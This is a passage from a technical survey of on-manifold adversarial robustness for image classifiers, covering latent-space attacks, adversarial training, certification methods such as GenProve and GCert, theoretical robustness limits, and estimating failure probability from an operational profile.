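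An average can also hide changes in the distribution. For randomly generated LSUN images at e = 0.5, the average distance (LAGS) falls only from 0.0619 to 0.0588 from the non-robust to the noise-trained network, but the share of images with no failure within 0.1 (LAGA) falls from 24.3% to 5.2%. Evidently, far fewer images are very hard to turn into errors for the noise-trained network.

These networks are small, and each robustness score comes from 600 images. On CelebA, a latent search within 0.1 found no failure for 32.8% of images with the non-robust network and 31.5% with the noise-trained one. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. The search may also miss more failures for some networks than for others. The results support the claim that noise training didn't greatly raise LARS, but they don't establish a precise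 ranking of the networks.

On MNIST, by contrast, LARS has no rank correlation with clean accuracy, and its ranking is closer to the pixel ranking. The classifiers' accuracies all lie within one percentage point of each other, so they can explain little of the variation in LARS. Generator failures may also have affected the MNIST distances.

Noise training didn't increase the latent distances on CelebA and LSUN, but it did increase the accompanying pixel changes. A conventionally trained network may fail when a latent step changes fine detail, while a noise-trained network is unaffected by that change and fails only when a step of the same length changes something larger.

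### Average error and the nearest error

Each valid on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so it is a generalization error in the sense of Stutz and colleagues. Test error measures how common these errors are, while severity measures how close the nearest one is to a given image, so a classifier can have almost no test error and still have an error close to nearly every image.

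*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with data whose manifold is known exactly. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

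They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on the sphere. This preserves the example's label and realism without a decoder. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

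where z is a rotated copy of the input, and answers "inner sphere" if the sum is below 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients αᵢ. Every point on that sphere gets the right answer only if no coefficient exceeds 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, most of its coefficients ended up outside the correct range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 coefficients, so the bad ones average out. An adversary can instead put all the weight on one bad coefficient. If that coefficient is 1.1, the sum is 1.1 and the answer is wrong.

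Average performance can improve while worst-case performance gets worse. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

The two quantities are still related. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if any classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

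$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The best arrangement is to put all the errors into one cap at an end of the sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. For 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about two in a million.

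This helps to explain the results on CelebA, because PIONEER's codes also lie on a sphere. In the scaled norm its radius is 1, and the "errors" are the codes whose decoded images the classifier gets wrong. The share p is then the accuracy on randomly generated images (LGA), and the formula gives a limit for LAGS, the average latent distance from those images:

| CelebA network | LGA | Limit from the formula | LAGS at e = 0.5 | LAGS as a share of the limit |
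|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 95.9% | 0.077 | 0.058 | 76% |
| Non-robust | 98.2% | 0.093 | 0.069 | 74% |
| Augmented | 97.5% | 0.087 | 0.066 | 76% |
| Robust | 97.1% | 0.084 | 0.064 | 77% |
| Both | 94.9% | 0.072 | 0.056 | 77% |

The comparison is rough because Buzhinsky and colleagues' search starts from shrunk codes and may leave the sphere, but the shares are very similar. Accuracy on generated images accounts for nearly all the differences between these five networks, and noise training accounts for almost none. On LSUN the shares vary more, from 58% for the undertrained network to 76% for the one trained with both methods. The two noise-trained networks come closest to the limit, which again suggests that noise training helped on LSUN after accounting for accuracy.

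Pixel robustness isn't tied to accuracy in this way, because real images vary much more in some pixel directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. Its pixel robustness could in principle improve about fivefold without any gain in accuracy. A Gaussian or spherical latent space varies equally in every direction, so it has no direction of unusually large variation in which errors could lie farther away.

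The formula gives only an upper limit, and a classifier can be far below it. Researchers have trained networks against latent attacks to find out how much latent robustness can change while accuracy stays the same.

### Training against latent attacks

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues avoided having to approximate the image manifold by changing the dataset. They trained a StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, found the latent code that best reproduced each photograph, and replaced the photograph with the decoded image. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all of which the generator can produce exactly.

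Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on this dataset normally, on pixel attacks (up to 4/255 per pixel), on latent attacks (up to 0.02 per coordinate), and on both kinds of attack. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, made the same comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using decoders that receive the class label. The 2022 paper's ImageNet figures match those of Lin and colleagues in almost every cell, so they don't count as a separate result. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under PGD in pixel space and in latent space.

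| Training | MNIST clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD | OM-ImageNet clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Latent attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
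| Both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Training on pixel attacks raises accuracy under latent attacks by only about 5 to 7 points, and training on latent attacks leaves accuracy under pixel attacks at or near zero on OM-ImageNet and in the low single digits elsewhere. Training on both gives most of the protection of each.

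Clean accuracy doesn't predict these latent scores. The four MNIST networks differ by less than half a percentage point on clean digits, but their accuracy under the latent attack ranges from 10.7% to 96.8%. Lin and colleagues also trained a network on single-step latent attacks, which had the highest clean accuracy of their networks, at 80.8%. Under latent PGD, it got only 20.2% right, compared with 27.5% for the less accurate network trained on PGD examples. This suggests that latent robustness is not the same thing as generalization.

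The MNIST figure of 96.8% may overstate the gain. The latent-trained network classified 99.7% of images correctly under a single-step latent attack, but only 98.6% of unmodified real digits. Attacked images shouldn't be easier to classify than clean ones. The decoder receives the true label and may leave traces of it in the image, which a network trained on such images can learn to recognise. The OM-ImageNet generator doesn't receive a label, so its results avoid this problem.

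Latent-space tests don't guarantee that a perturbed code keeps its label, although every image in OM-ImageNet is on the manifold by definition. A single generator covers all ten classes, and only the small limit on latent perturbations guards against label changes. Such changes would lower the scores of good classifiers in particular, so they can't easily explain why latent training raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 27.5%.

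Combined training also helped against attacks that the networks hadn't seen. On OM-ImageNet, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy under an adversarial fog effect was 31.8% with combined training and 19.8% with pixel training alone. Under an L2 pixel attack, the accuracies were 51.4% and 42.0%. Latent training alone was slightly better than pixel training alone against fog (22.4%) but did poorly against the L2 attack (5.9%).

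Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than pixel attacks. On MNIST, however, the pixel attack works better against their normal network, which keeps 3.9% accuracy under that attack and 10.7% under the latent attack. More importantly, the comparison depends on how large a change each attack is allowed to make. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limits by looking at the quality of the decoded images, and a smaller latent limit or a larger pixel limit could reverse the result.

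Xiao and colleagues compared directions at equal pixel size without using a decoder. They computed the directions in pixel space along which the training images of each class vary most and least, and restricted PGD to some of them. On a normal CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.1%, PGD reduced accuracy to 12% along the 500 directions of greatest variation and to 22% along the 500 directions of least variation. With all 3,072 directions, it reduced accuracy to about 5%.

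This need not contradict the finding that errors are closer off the manifold. Each of these attacks can use the same number of directions, whereas far more directions lead off a thin manifold than along it. The directions of greatest variation are also only a rough approximation of the manifold. For example, adding a broad pattern of light and dark from other images to a photograph of a cat doesn't necessarily produce another realistic cat.

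### Newer and larger classifiers

Most of these experiments used small images or networks from before 2021. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) attacks harder targets by searching the latent space of a diffusion model, using only the classifier's scores. At its default settings, the search reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers to 15.5%, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 20.8%. Adversarial training on pixel changes therefore gave no obvious protection, although the classifiers also differ in other ways.

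This result agrees with the table above, but damage to the images may partly explain it. With a larger query budget, accuracy fell to 9.6% and the attacked images had an FID of 59.2. FID rises when there are few images, so this figure alone doesn't show how many were damaged, but some of the answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable. The search also matters, since two earlier attacks with generative models, DiffAttack and ACA, left the same four classifiers with 43.9% and 35.4% accuracy, respectively.

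*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) studies a classifier that detects AI-generated images and is built on CLIP, a large pretrained vision-language model. Latent perturbations can't change the true label in this task, because every decoded image is AI-generated. Training on latent adversarial examples made the detector generalize better than training on any of the pixel attacks tried, although those also helped. This supports the idea that classifiers learn something different from latent examples, but the result may not carry over to object classifiers, which should ignore the generator traces that a detector relies on.

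### What decoder quality explains

Decoder quality doesn't explain why pixel robustness and latent robustness so often differ. They differ on OM-ImageNet, where the decoder reproduces every test image exactly, and also with the small decoders used for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Older CIFAR-10 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues fit this pattern, since training on PGD examples raised the pixel distance far more than the latent distance.

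The studies disagree about whether latent robustness follows accuracy largely because they varied different things. It mostly did when Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images, and when Buzhinsky and colleagues used training methods that didn't target latent failures. It didn't follow accuracy when Lin and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues trained directly against latent attacks. A tester comparing ordinary classifiers may therefore learn little from LARS that they couldn't learn from accuracy, but a developer who trains against latent attacks can't rely on accuracy to measure the effect.

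Whether latent training improves clean accuracy probably depends on decoder quality. Stutz and colleagues found a large gain on FONTS, especially with few training images, and the gain remained when they used a learned decoder instead of the exact manifold. It was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder matched the data less well. The gain returned on both datasets when they replaced the decoders with formulas for shifts, rotations and similar changes, and searched for the worst combination. The training method was otherwise much the same, which suggests that the decoders had reduced the gain.

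Latent perturbations also need to preserve the image's label. Stutz and colleagues tried using one decoder for all classes and reduced the limit on latent perturbations to 0.1. Some of the resulting examples still crossed into other classes, and training on them made the classifiers slightly less accurate than normal training did.

For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report that latent training lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 78.9%. The cause could be a poor decoder or too large a limit on the latent perturbations. Training another network on unperturbed reconstructions would help separate the two, because any drop in its accuracy would come from the decoder alone.

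An experiment by Lin and colleagues comes close to such a control. Their normal network, trained on decoded images, got 74.7% of the decoded test images right but only 67.2% of the original photographs. Latent training with PGD raised accuracy on the photographs to 73.9%, and the single-step version raised it to 79.2%. But none of these networks trained on the original photographs, so the gain may partly make up for what the decoder lost. The results don't show whether latent training would beat normal training on real photographs.

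## What can be proved over a region of latent space

Certification, or formal verification, can prove what a search cannot: that no code in a chosen region makes the classifier fail. It treats the decoder D and the classifier f as a single network that takes a code and returns class scores. For a region Z and a label y, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$f(D(z)) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

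Z contains infinitely many codes, so the verifier works with whole sets. It computes the set of outputs the first layer can produce from Z, then passes that set through the next layer, and so on to the last. If y has the highest score everywhere in the final set, the proof is complete. To save time, the verifier may replace a complicated set with a simpler, larger one that contains it. Any proof it finds is still valid, though it may fail to prove some true claims.

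### Following a segment through one ReLU

The easiest region to verify is a line segment between two codes, provided the network is piecewise linear. Many networks are piecewise linear because their only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a decoder with one ReLU turns a single number z into an image of two pixels:

$$x_1 = \max(0,\,2z) \qquad\qquad x_2 = 1 - z$$

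The classifier gives the right label whenever s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is positive, and the tester wants to prove that the label is right for every z from −1 to 1. The ReLU switches on at z = 0, so the verifier splits the segment there.

| z | x₁ | x₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Between neighbouring rows, s changes linearly, so its lowest value must be in the table. That value is 0.5, which proves that the label is right along the whole segment.

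Interval arithmetic, which takes less computation, tracks only the range of each number. Each pixel ranges from 0 to 2, so the method gives a lower bound of −0.5 for s, which is too low to prove the property. But s would be that low only if both pixels were 0, and the decoder never produces that image.

Exact tracking also shows how much of a segment is misclassified. If the classifier subtracts 1.2 instead of 0.5, the three values of s become 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8. The label is then wrong between z = −0.2 and z = 0.2, and right on the other 80% of the segment.

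### Why a ball is much harder

The pieces of a segment lie in a row, and two endpoints describe each one. In a latent ball, each ReLU switches along a surface, and these surfaces cross. A layer of 100 ReLUs can cut a line into at most 101 pieces, a plane into at most 5,051, and a ten-dimensional space into about 19 trillion. Later layers cut these pieces again. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust over a general region is NP-hard, so every known method takes extremely long in the worst case.

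Verifiers for pixel balls often avoid this by enclosing each set in a convex shape, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. This works badly after a decoder. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) gives the example of a latent segment along which a head turns from left to right. Any convex set that contains the first and last images also contains their pixel average, which shows the two faces overlaid. The verifier would have to prove that the classifier handles this meaningless image correctly too.

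### GenProve: bounding the share that keeps the label

Tracking a segment exactly can also take too much computation, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues found this a bigger problem for decoders than for classifiers. Their verifier therefore keeps the long pieces exact and encloses groups of short, neighbouring ones in boxes, which it passes through the later layers using interval arithmetic. The tool is called ApproxLine in the preprint and GenProve in the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021).

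Each piece or box has a weight equal to the share of the original segment it represents. The lower bound on the share with the correct label is the total weight of the exact pieces with that label and the boxes that lie entirely within the correct class. The upper bound also includes the weight of boxes that lie only partly within that class.

In the example with 1.2, suppose GenProve encloses the half from z = −1 to z = 0 in a box. Inside the box, s ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so anywhere from none to all of that half could be right. The other half is still exact and contributes 40%. The bounds are therefore 40% and 90%, while the true share is 80%. If the box covers only the codes from −1 to −0.5, s is at least 0.3 throughout, and both bounds equal 80%.

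Mirman and colleagues tested the method on CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with a network that detects 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". They drew line segments between the latent codes of 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, then bounded the average share of each segment on which the network's predictions matched those at the first endpoint. The upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and each calculation took under 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of memory, and a convex method proved nothing.

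Random sampling often reached the 60-second time limit before it gave equally narrow bounds at 99.99% confidence. For a share near 50%, it would need nearly four million decoded images to give bounds that narrow.

To test turning heads, they joined the code of a photograph to that of its mirror image with a line segment. For each of four autoencoders, they proved that the detector's answers for at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct along the whole segment. In another test they added a moustache, and the answers for 30 attributes provably stayed the same. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on only part of the segment, between 83.522% and 83.528% of it. This doesn't show that the detector was wrong on the rest, since someone who has gained facial hair may no longer count as beardless.

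These shares measure latent distance, not how far the head has turned. If the head turned only in the middle tenth of the segment, a classifier could fail throughout the turn and still be correct on 90% of the segment. Proving that the label never changes is harder than bounding a share. According to Hanspal and Lomuscio, whose own method is described below, GenProve's published experiments proved this for 23.8% of segments on a network with 64,000 activations.

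### GCert: one direction for each kind of change

A segment between two photographs may mix several changes, such as a turned head and lighter hair. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) introduces GCert, which instead represents each kind of change by a direction v in latent space. To certify a change up to strength A, the verifier checks every code z + av with a from 0 to A.

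For this segment to represent the intended change, the latent space has to meet two conditions:

- **Independence** means that moving along v changes only the intended property. Otherwise, a certificate for rotation might cover only digits that also become thicker as they turn.
- **Continuity** means that the image changes gradually as a increases, so that the segment includes every intermediate degree of the change. Otherwise, the decoder might pass from a rotation of 10 degrees to one of 20 through blurred images, leaving out the angles between.

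Yuan and colleagues train the generative model to satisfy continuity and check the result by sampling. The proof for the codes on the segment is exact, but the claim that the segment contains every intermediate rotation depends on those samples.

For geometric changes, the GCert paper compares its description of the inputs with that of DeepG, an earlier verifier that bounds each pixel's value over a range of rotations or similar changes. GCert's description is about 60% tighter according to the introduction, but its intervals are about 40% narrower in the detailed results. The two figures may describe the same result, since an interval that is 40% narrower is 60% as wide. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if the decoder reproduces the rotations accurately, because a decoder that omits some rotations could also have narrow intervals.

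The method also covers weather effects, changes of artistic style, and changes to a face such as opening or closing the eyes. On these single-direction segments, Yuan and colleagues can use complete verifiers, which always reach a definite answer given enough time and memory. The certificates are better supported for some kinds of change than for others, because a tester can compare a decoded rotation with an exact one but has no formula for how a particular face should look with its eyes closed.

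If a property is either present or absent, a tester could switch it on or off instead of moving along a direction in latent space. *Interpretable but Fragile?* inserts a layer of human-readable concepts into an image generator and reverses some of them. With eight concepts, there are only 28 ways to reverse two, so a tester could check them all. The paper picks the concepts at random, which gives an estimate instead of a proof. Even a complete check would apply only to the latent code the tester started from.

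### Certification without the decoder

In the CelebA experiments with GenProve, the decoder had three times as many neurons as the attribute detector, so it accounted for much of the computation. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the decoder from the proof. "LVM" stands for latent-variable model, a family that includes autoencoders and GANs.

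One approach divides the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and later layers, which turn the features into a class. It then trains a small invertible network that converts the features into a latent code of the same length. To verify a region, it runs this network backwards from codes to features and passes the features through the later layers. The approach still trains a decoder, but only to turn a failing code into an image that people can inspect.

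The table gives results for 100 segments, each joining a CelebA face to its mirror image. The classifier predicts gender from 64-by-64-pixel images. A later split leaves fewer of the classifier's layers to verify.

| Method | Activations to verify | Proved | Failure found | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
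| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | |
| Invertible network, latest split | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Invertible network, earliest split | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The invertible network makes verification much faster, but the rise from 61 proofs to 99 must come from a difference in what each method verifies rather than from the speed, because neither row has any undecided cases. The small decoder may produce poor images that the classifier gets wrong.

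The latest split may also make the test too easy. If the invertible network and the remaining layers were all linear, every point between two feature lists with the same label would also get that label. The verifier would then prove every segment whose endpoints were classified correctly, regardless of what the early layers did with real images of turning heads. The real layers aren't entirely linear, but the number of proofs tends to fall with earlier splits, to between 88 and 94.

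In Hanspal and Lomuscio's approach, a certificate applies to any image, real or generated, whose code lies in the region. If the region is a line segment, it contains the codes of almost no real photographs, because a line has no thickness. When they made images of objects at intermediate angles, most of the codes were close to the segment but not on it.

Certifying a region with some width would be more useful, but it is much harder. With codes of 32 numbers, they could verify boxes only up to 0.01 in each direction, and fewer than 10% of the boxes passed. They also tested changes to one coordinate at a time. For many images, the classifier was provably robust over almost the whole range of a coordinate trained to represent a particular change, such as a rotation. For the other coordinates, the proven range was much smaller.

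A failure in the features doesn't always produce a failing image. On CelebA, 34% of the failing codes still fooled the full classifier after decoding, compared with 85% on traffic signs and 70% on Fashion-MNIST. A short gradient search from each failing code raised these shares to 100%, 92% and 96%, respectively.

### From decoded images to real photographs

A certificate obtained through a decoder covers only images decoded from the chosen region, not real photographs that undergo the change the region is supposed to represent. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that the encoder may map some real examples of the change outside the region and some unrelated images inside it. The decoder may also leave the change out. Suppose a decoder never draws glasses, and the tester certifies the segment between the codes of a face without glasses and the same face with them. Every decoded image shows a face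 without glasses, so the proof may succeed even if real glasses always fool the classifier.

The certificate also starts from the reconstruction, so the tester has to check the original photograph separately. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same across the region is useful only if the true label does too.

Combining latent and pixel certificates could in principle extend the proof to real photographs. This would work if every real changed image lay within pixel distance δ of a decoded image in the region, and the classifier were certified for all pixel changes up to δ around each decoded image. The PIONEER autoencoders are far too inaccurate for this, because reconstruction alone changes a face much more than a typical pixel attack does.

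Models trained on pairs of original and changed images come closer to providing such a δ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes verification over these models' latent sets and says that generative models can provably capture real shifts in the data. But Wong and Kolter's guarantee doesn't cover the latent ball used in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

### A limit on every classifier

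The proofs so far apply to particular classifiers, but Fawzi and colleagues prove a result for all classifiers. If a smooth decoder generates the images from Gaussian codes, then even the best possible classifier gives most images a different label from some nearby image.

They define two distances for a generated image x = D(z). In-distribution robustness is the pixel distance to the nearest decodable image that gets a different answer, and unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest such image of any kind:

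$$r_{\text{in}}(x) = \min_{v}\ \|D(z+v)-x\| \ \ \text{with}\ \ f(D(z+v))\neq f(x)$$

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \ \ \text{with}\ \ f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$$

Let pᵢ be the share of generated images that the classifier assigns to class i, and let L be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the image can change as the code moves. The theorem then says that

$$\Pr\big[r_{\text{in}}(x)\le \eta\big] \ \ge\ \sum_i \Big[\Phi\big(a_i + \tfrac{\eta}{L}\big) - \Phi(a_i)\Big], \qquad a_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$$

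where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. If no class has more than half of the images, the right-hand side is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At η = 2L, this is 0.83.

The proof uses the way a Gaussian concentrates its probability:

1. The classifier divides latent space into one region for each answer. Everything outside the region for class i has probability 1 − pᵢ.
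2. Expand this outside set by a distance t in every direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, its probability becomes at least Φ(aᵢ + t), and it grows least when the boundary is flat.
3. The newly included codes belong to class i but are within t of a different answer. Adding them up over all classes gives the total share of such codes.
4. A latent step of length t changes the image by at most Lt, so setting t = η/L turns the latent result into one about pixels.

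Without step 4, the theorem applies directly to latent distance and needs no assumption about the decoder's smoothness. The table shows the smallest possible share of codes that lie within a given latent distance of a code the classifier answers differently.

| Latent distance | Two equal classes | Ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 63% |
| 1 | 68% | 89% |
| 2 | 95% | 99.5% |

These figures also imply that, with one decoder for two equal classes, no verifier can certify a latent ball of radius 2 around more than 5% of random codes, because the correct class changes inside the other balls. A line segment can avoid this limit by running parallel to the class boundary.

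The limit doesn't explain why Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify so few boxes. A box that extends 0.01 in each of 32 directions fits inside a ball of radius 0.057. At that distance, with two equal classes and roughly Gaussian codes, the theorem rules out robustness for only about 5% of the codes. Either the classifier's boundary was much closer to the codes than it had to be, or the verifier's approximations were too loose.

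### Latent dimension and smoothness

A latent distance of 2 is small compared with the length of a typical code, which is about √n in n dimensions. It is 20% of that length when n = 100 and 2% when n = 10,000. A Gaussian has the same spread along any single direction regardless of the number of dimensions, so the distance to a flat boundary doesn't grow with n.

The same comparison holds for images if they are scaled to have the same typical norm as the codes. Most images are then within 2L of an image that gets another answer, which is a small change if L is much smaller than √n. If L is close to √n, the bound allows changes about twice as large as the image and is not useful.

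Adding latent dimensions doesn't by itself make images less robust. If a tester adds numbers to the code and the decoder ignores them, the images and the pixel distances between them stay the same. The codes get longer, but once the tester rescales the images to match, L increases in the same proportion and the relative bound doesn't change.

Fawzi and colleagues also allow decoders that jump between separate groups of images, but the theorem then cannot predict pixel changes smaller than the largest jump.

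The theorem covers every change in a classifier's answer, including correct ones. If a single decoder generates images of both cats and dogs, even a perfect classifier must change its answer somewhere between them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that small changes to an image would also fool people if natural images came from a smooth decoder with many latent dimensions. If people are robust to such changes, that kind of decoder can't be an accurate model of natural images.

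With a separate decoder for each class, a perfect classifier gives the same answer for every code, so the bound is zero. For an imperfect classifier, the tester can apply the same argument to right and wrong answers instead of classes. The resulting bound depends on the error rate, like the one that accounted for most of the differences between the CelebA networks.

### How the two kinds of robustness are related

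Unconstrained robustness can't exceed in-distribution robustness, because every decodable change is also a pixel change. In ordinary networks it is often far smaller, but Fawzi and colleagues prove that replacing each input with the nearest decodable image before classifying it limits the gap. The modified classifier gives the same answers as the original on decodable images, and its unconstrained robustness is at least half its in-distribution robustness.

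Suppose an attacker moves a decodable image x by less than half of r_in. The decodable image nearest to the result is no farther from it than x is, so by the triangle inequality that nearest image lies within r_in of x. It therefore gets the same answer as x.

For a quarter of the generated images in the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier, the VGG network gave a different answer on some decodable image within a relative distance of 0.0048. With the replacement step, the corresponding distance for unrestricted changes would be at least 0.0024, about ten times the 0.00023 measured without it.

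Defense-GAN uses the same replacement idea, and it failed under attack. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the original image is decodable and that the defence always finds the nearest decodable image. A real defence searches only approximately, and its decoder can't reproduce most photographs exactly. Even with a perfect search, the classifier would be easy to fool if its in-distribution robustness were low.

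## Estimating how often a classifier will fail

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier usually wants to know its failure probability, the chance that it will mislabel the next image. The distance to the nearest error doesn't determine this probability, because a classifier such as the two-sphere network of Gilmer and colleagues can have an error close to nearly every input and still almost never fail.

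Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the failure probability as

$$\lambda = \int \mathbf{1}[f \text{ mislabels } x]\; p(x)\,dx$$

where the indicator 1[·] is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The distribution p is the operational profile, a term from software engineering for how often each input occurs in use.

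The profile can affect the failure rate as much as the classifier does. Suppose a classifier mislabels 4% of stop signs and 1% of speed limit signs. Its error rate is 2.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 1.3% on a road where nine in ten signs are speed limit signs and the rest are stop signs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note that developers often balance their data on purpose, so a test set may not match the profile.

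### Why the profile is easier to estimate from codes

A tester could estimate a profile directly by dividing the space of images into cells and counting how many images from actual use fall in each. Pixel space has far too many cells for this. Classing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as "dark" or "light" gives about 10²³⁶ cells, and the dataset has only 70,000 images. Encoding each image as eight numbers and dividing the range of each number into ten intervals reduces the count to 100 million cells.

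That is still far more cells than images, so the tester also has to smooth the counts. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump K of width h on the code zⱼ of each of the n images and averaging the bumps:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_h(z-z_j)$$

This step needs no labels, so a tester can use raw images from earlier deployments. But the result depends heavily on the width of the bumps. If they are too narrow, the profile covers little beyond the images already collected, and if they are too wide, it includes codes that never occur.

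### Adding up the cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate two numbers for each cell i, its probability qᵢ under the profile and the classifier's failure rate λᵢ inside it. The failure probability is then

$$\lambda = \sum_i q_i \lambda_i$$

Here is an invented example with three cells.

| Cell | Probability | Failure rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear daylight | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
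| B, rain | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C, snow at night | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0057 |

The classifier should fail on 0.57% of images, and more than half of those failures come from the rarest cell. If snowy nights rise to 5% of images and clear days fall to 86%, the failure rate roughly triples to about 1.8%, even though the classifier is the same.

Both numbers for each cell are estimates, and their errors carry over to the total. If the two are independent, the variance of one product is

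$$\mathrm{Var}(q_i\lambda_i) = \lambda_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i) + q_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i) + \mathrm{Var}(q_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i)$$

Suppose the standard error is 0.004 for cell C's probability and 0.05 for its failure rate. The product then has a standard error of about 0.0013, mostly from uncertainty about how often snowy nights occur. Ignoring the uncertainty in the other cells, a 97.5% upper bound on the total is 0.57% + 1.96 × 0.13%, or about 0.83%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also assume that the cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. The assumption can't be exactly true of the probabilities, because they have to add up to 1.

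To measure a cell's failure rate, the tester also needs the right label for everything in it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that images with different labels are always at least some distance 2r apart. If the cells are smaller than r, each should contain only one label. They estimate r from the data they already have, so a future image could still be closer than 2r to one with a different label. To be safe, they assign a failure rate of 1 to any cell found to contain two labels.

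Empty cells are a bigger problem, since they contain no labelled example. For these, the method takes random points from the cell and treats the classifier's most common answer as correct. If the classifier is wrong on 70% of a cell and gives the same wrong answer each time, the method records a failure rate of 30%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues assume that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this ensures that the most common answer is correct, given enough samples. But with ten classes, a classifier that is right 20% of the time beats guessing, and its most common answer can easily be wrong.

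### Results on points and images

The first three rows of the table are for artificial datasets of points in a square, and the last two are for image datasets. The fourth column weights all tested cells equally, while the last column weights each cell by its probability.

| Data | Cells tested | Test error | Average cell failure rate | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
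| Points, sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, errors cluster near the class boundary, where the data are also densest, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. The published upper bound of 0.4899% is barely higher and looks too low, because the reported mean and variance would give nearly 0.9% under the paper's formula. The published bound matches the result of adding 1.96 times the variance instead of 1.96 times its square root. Either the bound is wrong or the variance column lists standard deviations.

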